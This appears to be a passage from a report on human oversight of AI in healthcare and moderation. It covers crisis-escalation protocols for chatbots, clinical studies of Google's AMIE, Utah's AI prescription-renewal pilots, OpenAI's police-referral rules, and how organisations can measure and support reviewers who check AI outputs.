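| Element | Clinic's message tool | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The tool or a member of staff notices a message about suicide, self-harm or a wish to be dead. The tool immediately shows crisis and emergency numbers and stops drafting replies. | The safety classifier flags a conversation. The chatbot immediately shows crisis and emergency numbers for the user's country and keeps talking. |
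| Responsible person | The duty nurse named on the day's rota | The safety reviewer on shift, with a mental health clinician on call |
| Time limit | Read the message within 10 minutes and phone the patient within 20. When the clinic is closed, the alert goes to the local crisis team. | Read the conversation within 30 minutes, at any hour |
| Permitted actions | Phone the patient, read the medical record, arrange an assessment that day or send an ambulance. Only a clinician who has spoken to the patient may close the alert. | Dismiss a false alarm, alert the user's chosen contact or linked parent, or pass the case to the clinician. Only the clinician may call emergency services, and only if an attempt seems to be under way and the company knows where the user is. |
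| Record | The message, times, decisions and reasons, in the patient's medical record | The flagged passage, times, decisions and reasons, in a restricted log that the company deletes after a fixed period |
| If nobody responds | After 10 minutes, the alert goes to the duty doctor, and after 20 to the clinical manager. If the patient does not answer two calls, the nurse tries the patient's emergency contact and then emergency services. | After 30 minutes, the alert goes to a team at another site, and after 60 to the head of safety. The crisis numbers stay on the screen. The chatbot never says that help is on its way. |

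The triggers differ because clinic staff read patients' messages anyway, so a nurse can start the protocol when the software misses something, whereas the company has to depend on its classifier. The clinic's tool stops drafting replies because a nurse is about to phone, but the chatbot's user might have nobody to talk to if it stopped.

The company's reviewer cannot question the user as the nurse can, and may have no clinical training, so a clinician has to be available for difficult cases. The company allows its reviewer more time because false alarms will create a queue, but it has to have reviewers on duty at all hours because its users live in every time zone. A clinic that closes at six needs an agreement with a crisis team that works overnight.

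The nurse and the reviewer differ most in the actions they are permitted to take. The nurse has a phone number and an address, and can require a conversation before anyone closes the alert. The reviewer has to close most alerts based on the text alone. The sample makes it harder for the company to place an emergency call because its staff could easily send the police to the wrong address, or to someone who was writing fiction. It still allows the call because a user who has described taking an overdose may be unable to phone for help.

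The clinic keeps its record in the medical notes so that the next clinician knows what happened. The chatbot's user never agreed to a technology company keeping a medical record, but the company needs enough detail to find out later why an alert went unanswered for two hours. If everyone at the clinic fails to reach the patient, someone can still go to the patient's home, whereas the company's fallback is mostly to have another person read the alert. The chatbot must therefore not suggest that help is coming, since a user who believed it might not call for help.

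### Crisis referral and monitoring in 21 mental health chatbots

Few published chatbots have protocols as complete as these. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies from 11 countries. The most common response to a crisis was to direct the user to a helpline or emergency service. One system went further by switching from ChatGPT to scripted replies with crisis lines when it detected suicidal content. Another, Clare R, referred the user to crisis services and blocked further use of the app. Blocking the app prevents the chatbot from making things worse, but it also removes something the user had turned to for support.

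In several studies, users received only a general instruction to seek help in an emergency. HopeBot, a chatbot that screens for depression, answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care. Some jurisdictions now legally require chatbot companies to have a crisis protocol, but a protocol doesn't help users whose messages fail to trigger it.

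Human monitoring was less common. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe seven chatbots with some form of it. The monitoring ranged from ComPeer, where the research team stayed in contact with participants, to Therabot, where clinicians supervised every response. Therabot's clinicians intervened 13 times to correct inappropriate content, such as medical advice, and to give safety guidance. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot.

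The clinicians overseeing Therabot apparently contacted users after an inappropriate response, so they were correcting replies that users had already seen. The review calls this human-in-the-loop, but under the definitions used here it is human-on-the-loop oversight with every case reviewed. It limits how long a bad answer goes uncorrected but does not stop users from seeing it.

Therabot's 13 interventions followed errors that clinicians found because they were looking for them. Chatbots whose studies reported no interventions were not necessarily safer. Only two of the 21 studies formally monitored adverse events, and none defined what would count as one. Five also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so their crisis protocols were rarely needed.

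A later pilot reported no adverse events, but this is weak evidence of safety. Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, gave university students a chatbot to use between group counselling sessions. They excluded students with suicidal thoughts, and the 17 who completed the programme sent a median of 15 messages. With so few people, the true rate of adverse events could still be as high as about one in six.

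Some reviews define oversight so broadly that it sounds more common than it is. Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance*, found human or expert oversight in 15 of 24 reports on chatbots that support cancer patients. Their count includes experts who helped write or check the content in advance. Only eight reports described crisis escalation or referral.

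Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that services would have the resources to supervise every response, as Therabot's researchers did, and suggest that software should choose conversations for people to check. They also warn that the published studies under-represent commercial products, so some companies may have better protocols than their review suggests.

### Approval after the conversation: g-AMIE

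A clinician can keep control of a chatbot's advice without following the conversation live. Vedadi and colleagues at Google tested this approach, which they call asynchronous oversight, using g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version of the company's diagnostic chatbot, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE). g-AMIE interviews the patient but withholds individual medical advice, meaning any diagnosis, test or treatment suggested for that person, until a physician has reviewed the case.

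One part of the system interviews the patient. A second checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual advice. After the interview, a third writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician later sees the note, the draft and the full transcript on one screen, can edit them, and then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

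Actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios, typing their answers. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 other clinicians (ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants). Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note for review. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interviews. Independent physicians then rated the results, and an AI grader checked the diagnoses.

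| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Warning symptoms covered | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Message accepted by the reviewing physician, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

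Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. The reviewing physicians also consistently corrected details the system had made up.

The physicians' review helped less than one might expect. Their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in only four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Independent raters thought the physicians had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43% of cases. Some of this may reflect disagreement between doctors, and some edits added safety advice that the ratings did not capture well. The physicians also had no training for the task. Still, the high quality of the final result came mainly from g-AMIE's own work, so the study is better evidence for the AI's interviewing than for the value of the approval step.

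The comparison with clinicians is also weaker than it appears in the table. Physicians normally discuss a diagnosis as they take a history, but in the study they had to suppress that habit, in writing and without practice. Vedadi and colleagues say the results should not be read as a measure of how these professionals perform in their ordinary work. Only one rater judged whether each interview contained medical advice, a question on which raters often disagree.

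The patients were actors, so their condition could not worsen while they waited for a physician to read the note. In a real clinic, the protocol would need a deadline for the review and a way for a patient with chest pain to bypass it. In interviews, the reviewing physicians said they wanted more ways to escalate a case and to contact the patient directly, which would mean adding to the protocol's list of permitted actions.

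### Stopping a live conversation: the AMIE clinic study

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston then tried AMIE with real patients, under closer supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the appointment. This version did discuss possible diagnoses, and presented them as matters to raise with the clinician.

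Seven internal medicine physicians took turns to supervise. One of them watched each conversation as it happened, through a video call in which the patient shared the screen. The supervisor had to interrupt if any of four things occurred:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress caused by the conversation with the AI
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
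- a request from the patient to stop

After the chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient, corrected any errors and completed a short survey about interruptions. The protocol set clear triggers, made one person responsible, required immediate action and produced a record. The researchers paused after the first ten patients to check that the supervision worked.

No supervisor stopped a conversation. In three cases, the supervisor addressed the patient during or at the end of the chat. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming.

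By the rule of three, no stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The third criterion also left room for judgement, so a stricter supervisor might have stopped the chat that raised a possible emergency, and the study would then have reported one safety stop. The patients were relatively low-risk because clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Two patients who should have been excluded still reached AMIE because the reason recorded for their visit was not what they wanted to discuss.

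The handover to the next clinician was less reliable than the live supervision. The research team emailed each transcript to the clinician who would see the patient, but in 16 of the 60 surveys these clinicians completed, they said they had not had a chance to read it. The transcripts were not part of the medical record system. A handover protocol is incomplete unless someone checks that the clinician has opened the message.

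Supervising every chat was sensible for a first trial, but it takes physician time on top of the appointment. A clinic that adopted AMIE would want to reduce supervision, but 100 supervised conversations without a comparison group cannot show how much it could safely remove.

### Reducing approval in stages: Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing a protocol that removes advance approval in stages. The state launched a pilot in January 2026 in which an AI system from Doctronic handles prescription renewal requests, according to TechTarget. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically do not allow this. Utah waived the requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

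The system can renew 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A licensed professional must already have prescribed the drug. As with Legion's psychiatric renewals, the AI may not change the treatment or handle controlled substances.

According to Healthesystems, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. Pharmacists can tell which renewals came from the AI and can escalate any of them to a Doctronic physician. Doctronic must also report its renewals, refusals and physicians' decisions to the state each month.

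About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

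Results from the first five months of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah came out in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which reports the results, notes that the pilot was still in its first stage, that the sample was small and that the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review.

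At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommendations to renew, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of them. In the second stage, those 65 prescriptions would reach the pharmacy before a physician reviewed them. The harm might be small, since Doctronic rated the risk from the disagreements reported to the state as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. But 91% agreement is well below the more than 98% that Utah requires before Legion can leave its first stage. Agreement is also an imperfect test, because a physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may defer to it.

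A protocol for reducing review should therefore set a required level of agreement as well as a number of cases, as Utah's rules for Legion do. It should also state what would bring back advance review. Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. The state's AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, which was a good answer during the first stage but will no longer be true in the second.

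Utah has continued to expand the experiment. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that it now includes pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on.

### When company staff call the police

Consumer companies have to decide when to refer a case outside the company. OpenAI staff use structured criteria to assess whether other people are in danger, and refer the case to the police if they are. If users seem likely to harm themselves, ChatGPT directs them to crisis resources or emergency help, and staff may alert a parent or chosen contact.

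The difference exists because someone who threatens others may not want help, and the possible victims don't know they are in danger. A suicidal user can still accept help, and might stop confiding in a chatbot that could send police to their home. These reasons are weaker for a user who is about to die and will not call anyone, so the sample protocol above allows an emergency call in that case.

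The Tumbler Ridge case exposed a weakness in the rule about danger to others, which at the time required signs of credible and imminent planning. OpenAI banned the attacker's account without making a referral. About eight months later, in February 2026, the attacker killed eight people and injured about 25, according to Canadian police cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

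OpenAI said in its letter to the Canadian minister on 26 February 2026 that it had made the rule more flexible. Staff can now refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult decisions. The company said it would have referred the account under the new rule. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and regular checks of its automated systems' thresholds.

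The new rule should catch more real threats, because people who plan violence may not describe the whole plan to a chatbot. It will also send the police to more people who were angry or fantasising and would never have acted. The letter gives no figures for referrals or for how many the police found justified, so it does not show how well the company balances catching threats against avoiding needless referrals.

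OpenAI began revising its criteria "several months" before the letter, and so probably before the attack. The letter does not mention searching earlier bans under the new criteria, which might have found this account in time to act. An organisation that lowers its escalation threshold should review recent cases that fell just below the old one.

The ban was also easy to evade. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second ChatGPT account. It passed that account to the police and promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban.

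In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Other lawsuits claim that the company's global affairs team rejected recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. Whether or not the claim is true, a referral protocol should state who may overrule a recommendation to call the police and on what grounds, and require that person to sign the record. Otherwise, a reviewer who correctly recognises a danger may have no power to act on it.

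## Keeping reviewers attentive and free to disagree

A protocol that lets reviewers reject an AI system's output does not ensure that they examine it closely or feel safe rejecting it, so an organisation has to check its reviewers as well as the system. Many organisations start with the agreement rate, the share of outputs that reviewers accept, but it is not very informative on its own.

### What an agreement rate can show

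Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators. The tool adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much police protection the woman gets. VioGén is simpler than most AI, but officers, like people who review AI outputs, choose whether to accept or challenge its result. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers kept the assigned level in 95% of cases.

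Eticas, which audits algorithms, concludes that officers are handing their judgement over to the tool. That may be true, but careful officers would also agree with the tool 95% of the time if it were right 95% of the time. The agreement rate also depends on the rules, which let officers raise the risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thinks it too high has no way to disagree. The figure comes from a 2014 study, and Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025) describes a newer version of the tool, VioGén 2, with new indicators and recalibrated algorithms.

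A change in how often reviewers agree with a tool can be more informative than the rate itself. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on the tool more when the pandemic increased their workload. Unless the tool also became more accurate, they probably agreed with it more partly because they had less time.

A reviewer's rate of agreement with an AI system shows little about how well they catch its errors. For example, if the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and three reviewers each override 50 decisions, all three have an agreement rate of 95%, whether or not the decisions they overrode were errors.

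| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides every error and nothing else | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides at random | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | About 95 |
| Overrides only correct outputs | 0 | 50 | 100 |

To tell these reviewers apart, the organisation has to establish the right answer for a sample of the outputs they accepted and a sample of those they overrode. It can then calculate the share of errors each reviewer caught and the share of correct outputs each one overrode.

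An organisation can use a system's error rate and a reviewer's override rate to work out the largest share of errors the reviewer could have caught, even if it doesn't know which ratings were wrong. The hypothetical message tool gets 8% of its urgency ratings wrong, so a nurse who overrides 1% of a typical mix of ratings can have caught at most an eighth of the errors.

### Seeded test cases

When errors are rare, it can take months to collect enough of them to judge a reviewer. Airport security addresses this with Threat Image Projection, software that adds realistic but fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals while a screener checks luggage. The screener has to respond as if each threat were real, and immediately learns whether they caught or missed it. The EDPS suggests that similar tests could keep the people who oversee automated decisions engaged.

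These seeded test cases, which contain a known error, also make errors less rare. A reviewer who would otherwise encounter one error in ten working days would encounter 11 if one seeded error were added each day. The practice should help most if the seeded errors resemble real ones, so mistakes that monitoring has already uncovered are a good source.

Suppose a reviewer catches 28 of 40 seeded errors, or 70%. With so few cases, luck has a large effect on the score. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a proportion, gives:

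centre = (0.70 + 1.96² ÷ 80) ÷ (1 + 1.96² ÷ 40) = 0.682

margin = 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 40 + 1.96² ÷ 6,400) ÷ (1 + 1.96² ÷ 40) = 0.137

95% interval = 0.682 ± 0.137, or about 55% to 82%

The reviewer may therefore miss anywhere from under a fifth to nearly half of such errors. If ten similar reviewers together caught 280 of 400, the interval for the share caught would narrow to about 65% to 74%. Seeded tests are better for checking whether a department's review works than for ranking its reviewers. The organisation also needs to count wrongly rejected outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors.

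Seeding errors is riskier in live care than in an airport. A screener who misses a fictional gun lets through a harmless bag, but if a hospital changed a real patient's rating from urgent to routine and the nurse missed it, the patient would wait longer for care. The hospital should use fictional patients or old cases, and its software must stop an approved test from reaching a patient, a pharmacy or a medical record. Staff also have to keep the tests out of the monitoring data. Adding 20 seeded errors to a month's 400 checked messages would raise the tool's measured error rate from 8% to about 12.4%, enough to trigger an alert on the control chart.

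Reviewers who know about the tests may mistake a real emergency for a test. They should know that tests exist, but the software should identify a test only after they have responded to it. Each test also takes time from real patients. A hospital could pause the tests when the queue is long, but then it would not learn how nurses perform when they are busiest and perhaps most likely to miss something.

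Planting test cases is safer in reviews done after the event, when nobody is waiting for an answer. A chatbot company could add old conversations with known faults to the random samples its staff review. The results would show whether reviewers recognise a bad answer, but not how alert they are when a message about suicide arrives at three in the morning.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

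Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the system's. The EDPS suggests this for non-urgent tasks, to reduce automation bias and make it easier to detect. Answering first did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment, so organisations should not rely on it to prevent deference. They can still use the first answers to see how far a system is influencing its reviewers.

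Suppose a nurse rates 200 messages before seeing the tool's ratings, and disagrees with the tool on 30. She then changes 24 of those 30 ratings to match it. If a senior nurse finds that the tool was wrong in 12 of the 24, the first nurse gave up 12 correct judgements. Someone who saw only her final ratings, which agree with the tool's 97% of the time, would not know this and might be reassured.

The nurse has to read every message in full, which uses up much of the time the tool was meant to save. The hospital could therefore ask the nurse for a first judgement on only a random tenth of messages.

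Having reviewers record their own judgement first is harder when the AI drafts replies, because a nurse who had already written a full reply would have no use for the draft. She could instead note her main conclusion, such as "needs a call today", before opening the draft. In Google's g-AMIE study, physicians saw the AI's diagnosis and draft message alongside the transcript, so the study cannot show how much the AI influenced them.

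### Second readers

A second reviewer may catch what the first one missed. The EDPS calls this the "four-eyes principle" and describes two versions. In the sequential version, the second reviewer checks the first one's decision, while in the parallel version, both judge the case without knowing what the other decided. The sequential version allows more reflection, but the second reviewer may defer to the first, much as reviewers defer to an AI system.

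If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors independently, each misses 30%, and together they miss 30% of 30%:

share caught = 1 − (0.30 × 0.30) = 91%

Reviewers are rarely that independent. They may have trained together, and they may use the same screen and find the same errors hard to see. Suppose that 20 of every 100 errors are too subtle for either reviewer to notice. If each reviewer catches 70 errors, each is catching 87.5% of the other 80. If they miss those 80 independently, together they catch about 79. If both always missed exactly the same errors, the second reviewer would add nothing.

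If both readers see reassuring output from an AI system, they can both miss the same problem in a case. One of them should therefore read the case without seeing the output, as in some of the monitoring described earlier.

Readers may also try less hard if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. If this lowered each reader's detection rate from 70% to 45%, the pair would catch about 70%, no more than one attentive reader. The organisation could use seeded cases to check for this, provided it scores each reader separately.

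A second reader also adds false alarms. If each reader independently rejects 5% of correct outputs, and either can block an output alone, together they will block almost 10%. The organisation therefore needs a rule for settling disagreements, such as referring them to a third reader. In most settings it will also have to reserve second readings for high-risk cases, as the Swedish breast screening trial did.

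### How targets and managers suppress overrides

An attentive reviewer may notice an error and still let it through. According to the EDPS, Robodebt employees in theory had the power and understanding to reject the debt notices, but they also had targets to meet.

A daily processing target can limit overrides even if no manager forbids them. Suppose it takes five minutes to approve a debt notice and 30 minutes to challenge one, and each employee must process 80 a day. Approving all 80 takes 400 minutes of a 480-minute day, which leaves 80 minutes. Each challenge takes 25 extra minutes, so the employee has time for only three. If eight of the 80 notices are wrong, at least five will go out however conscientious the employee is.

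Managers in Poland's employment service sometimes prohibited advisers from overriding the system. The EDPS reports that advisers also had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that the way the system presented its results made it hard to judge whether a category suited the person. Lifting the prohibition alone might therefore have changed little.

Managers can discourage overrides without intending to. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the system is clearly responsible for the mistake, but one who accepts a bad output can blame the system. An organisation can reduce this imbalance by checking accepted outputs as carefully as overridden ones, and by not punishing an override that was reasonable at the time. It can also give reviewers credit for the time it takes to challenge an output.

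The EDPS warns against making the reviewer a scapegoat when something goes wrong. If a controller misses an alert, the EDPS wants investigators to ask why the controller had so many alerts to deal with. Investigators should also get better information this way, since people who expect blame have a reason to hide their mistakes.

### Company interests and fairness

Reviewers may also let a bad output stand because it suits their employer or reflects a bias they share. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

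The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". Each did as many sums as possible in five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and played a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model to recommend applicants. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind left out both.

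Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, with advice from a generic model, advice from a fair model, or no AI. The instructions warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They were still as likely to follow its advice as those with the fair model were to follow theirs, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. Germans and Italians both tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

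In a smaller part of the project, Gaudeul and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment. The participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common it is for professionals to put company interests first.

The experiment's payments may have encouraged a similar attitude. Professionals earned more if their chosen applicant did more sums or repaid more money, but earned nothing extra for choosing fairly. Many employers similarly reward results even when they ask for fairness. An organisation that wants reviewers to stop discrimination has to say when fairness should outweigh performance and support reviewers who act on that.

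### How Penda Health changed the response to alerts

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tried to change how its clinicians responded to an AI tool called AI Consult. The tool checks the clinician's work, which reverses the usual arrangement. As the clinician fills in the patient's record, a language model checks for possible mistakes and shows green for no concern, yellow for advice or red for a serious problem. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it, so they still have to judge whether the AI is right.

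Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, over 39,849 patient visits. For those without it, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Penda could therefore compare the two groups' "left in red" rates, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved.

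At first the rates were similar, at 35% to 40%, so showing clinicians the alerts had made little difference. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound. It then began what it called active deployment:

- At each clinic, a respected colleague shared tips and gave weekly coaching.
- In training sessions, clinical leaders discussed real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert and improved a patient's care.
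- Each clinician received their own left-in-red rate and saw how it compared with their colleagues'. Many were surprised.
- Managers publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Independent physicians also rated a sample of the records without knowing who had used the tool. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than the others, a difference that chance could explain. In the following seven weeks, they made 12.7% fewer. The reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6.4% to 16%, but the reduction in errors in choosing tests did not.

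Peer support and measurement probably helped, but the study cannot separate their effect from that of other changes. During the first month, Penda also adjusted the alerts and fixed a fault that had delayed them. By the second period, clinicians had also had more practice with the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Some clinicians had ignored alerts because they usually wrote up visits afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit. An organisation that treated every ignored alert as carelessness would have missed this cause. The extra checking also lengthened the median visit, from 13 minutes without the tool to 16.4 with it.

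The average also obscured the fact that coaching did not work for every clinician. By the end, the best tenth of clinicians left almost no alerts in red, but the rate among those with the most unresolved alerts had started to rise again. Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians had generally disengaged.

Penda's measure can discourage disagreement because it rewards clinicians for clearing the AI's red alerts, whether or not the alerts are right. The physician raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, compared with 34% of those that ended green. Red alerts were therefore useful warnings, but the raters found no treatment error in about a third of the visits that ended with one. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Penda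 could let clinicians record a reason for rejecting an alert, have a colleague check a sample of the reasons, and exclude justified rejections from the measure.

A later randomised trial tested the tool in Penda's clinics without added incentives to use it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but chance could explain the result.

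Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. Even if all 232 refusals were unjustified, clinicians partly or fully followed the alert in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions. A count of accepted and rejected alerts could have recorded all 484 as agreement.

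These results fit the idea that clinicians need more than an alert on a screen, but they do not prove that peer support would have helped. The trial had no comparison group that received extra support, and Agweyu and colleagues note that Penda already had regular audits, peer review and performance feedback.

### Clinicians and contracted moderators

Clinicians are in a relatively strong position to disagree with an AI system because they have a licence, a duty to the patient and a recognised right to use their professional judgement. An employer can still rank or overload them, however. Content moderators who check what an automated system has flagged on social media often have none of these protections. The EDPS reports that major technology companies often outsource this work to subcontractors with poor working conditions.

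Moderators may have only seconds to assess each item, whereas the median consultation in Agweyu and colleagues' trial lasted 11 minutes. At that pace, a clinician would see about 38 patients in seven hours, while a moderator who spent 30 seconds on each item would judge 840. A moderator with so little time cannot weigh the context and will find it easiest to agree with the system.

Job insecurity makes disagreement riskier and can make tests threatening. Suppose a subcontractor dismisses anyone who catches 70% or less of 40 seeded errors. A moderator who catches 80% on average has about a 9% chance of failing through bad luck. In a team of 50 such moderators, about four would lose their jobs this way, and the rest might learn to reject anything doubtful. The company should use small tests to decide who needs help, and collect much more evidence before it penalises anyone.

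The material can harm reviewers. Moderators see graphic violence and child abuse, often without counselling, and the EDPS argues that these conditions also weaken moderation. Seeded cases would add to reviewers' exposure, so a company should use the mildest examples that still test the skill being checked. It can also limit the hours each reviewer spends on the worst material and let reviewers move to other work without losing pay.

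The EDPS is describing social media, and staff who review chatbot conversations may have better conditions. They mostly read text, but some of it comes from people who are thinking about killing themselves, and the reviewer may never learn what happened to those people. Stable contracts, fair pay and healthy hours, which the EDPS recommends for all human overseers, would make it easier for these staff to stay attentive and to disagree with the classifier. They also need enough time for each case. Raising it from 30 seconds to two minutes would require four times as many reviewers for the same number of cases.

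## Staff training and the loss of skill

A reviewer who has enough time and feels free to disagree still has to recognise a wrong output. Training can help, but if the AI does most of the work, reviewers may gradually lose the skill they need to judge its output.

### Three kinds of training

General AI education, the subject of the AI Act's AI literacy rules, teaches how AI systems work and why they fail. A nurse who uses the hypothetical message tool would learn, for example, that a language model can produce false statements that sound confident. System-specific instruction covers one product's known faults, such as a tendency to underrate chest symptoms mentioned late in a long message. In error practice, the nurse reviews old messages, some with wrong ratings, and finds out immediately which errors she missed.

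A nurse could do well in a general course and still know nothing about the system's fault with long messages. System-specific instruction goes out of date when the provider changes the model. Practice on real errors takes the most preparation, because someone has to collect the errors and establish the right answers, but it is the closest to the nurse's job.

The EDPS recommends elements of all three. In its list, the people who oversee a system should learn:

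- how the system works, and its capabilities and limits
- real cases in which it was wrong, and how to respond to the most common failures
- the procedure for approving or rejecting an output
- the tools for correcting the system or taking back control
- the purpose of the review, including which errors do most harm (a bank that wrongly blocks a payment annoys a customer, but a missed breast cancer can kill)
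- criteria for judging outputs that have no objectively right answer, such as whether a comment is toxic

The EDPS adds that trainees who experience a system's failures firsthand may become less prone to automation bias. It cites a study of diagnostic aids in process control, as in industrial plants. The finding is a good reason to try this training with clinicians and moderators, but it doesn't show that the training works for them.

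Two of the EDPS's examples involve inadequate training. In the Basque Country, police officers and judges used a tool that predicts severe violence by a partner. Many reportedly had too little training to interpret its scores, and some followed them uncritically. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots had not been adequately trained to fly manually in those conditions. They failed to correct a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Reviewers therefore need to be able to question a system's output and to do the work themselves if the system stops.

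### Trained physicians who received wrong advice

A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences tested how well physicians trained to use AI cope with its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the randomised trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

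Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for 22 physicians and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other 22. Three physicians who did not know each participant's group then scored the answers for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

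The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted loss on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. Reading the advice was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

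Twenty hours of training therefore did not make these physicians reliably reject bad advice. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because all of them had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or many more. To find out, researchers would have to randomise the training as well as the advice.

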